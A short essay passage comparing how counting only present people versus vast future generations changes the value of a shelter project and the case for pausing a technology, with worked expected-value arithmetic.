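The choice of projects changes too. A sealed refuge that holds 500 people and has a 1% chance of being needed saves five living people in expectation. If bed nets save a life for $4,000, the refuge is worth $20,000. Someone who expects those 500 people to rebuild civilisation and have 10^24 descendants would pay almost anything for it.

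Counting only people alive today also limits how much delay is justified. If a pause postponed a technology that would otherwise have prevented every death from disease and old age, each year of delay could lead to up to 62 million deaths. On this view, a year's pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 10^24 future people are also counted, a reduction of less than one in ten quadrillion would be enough.
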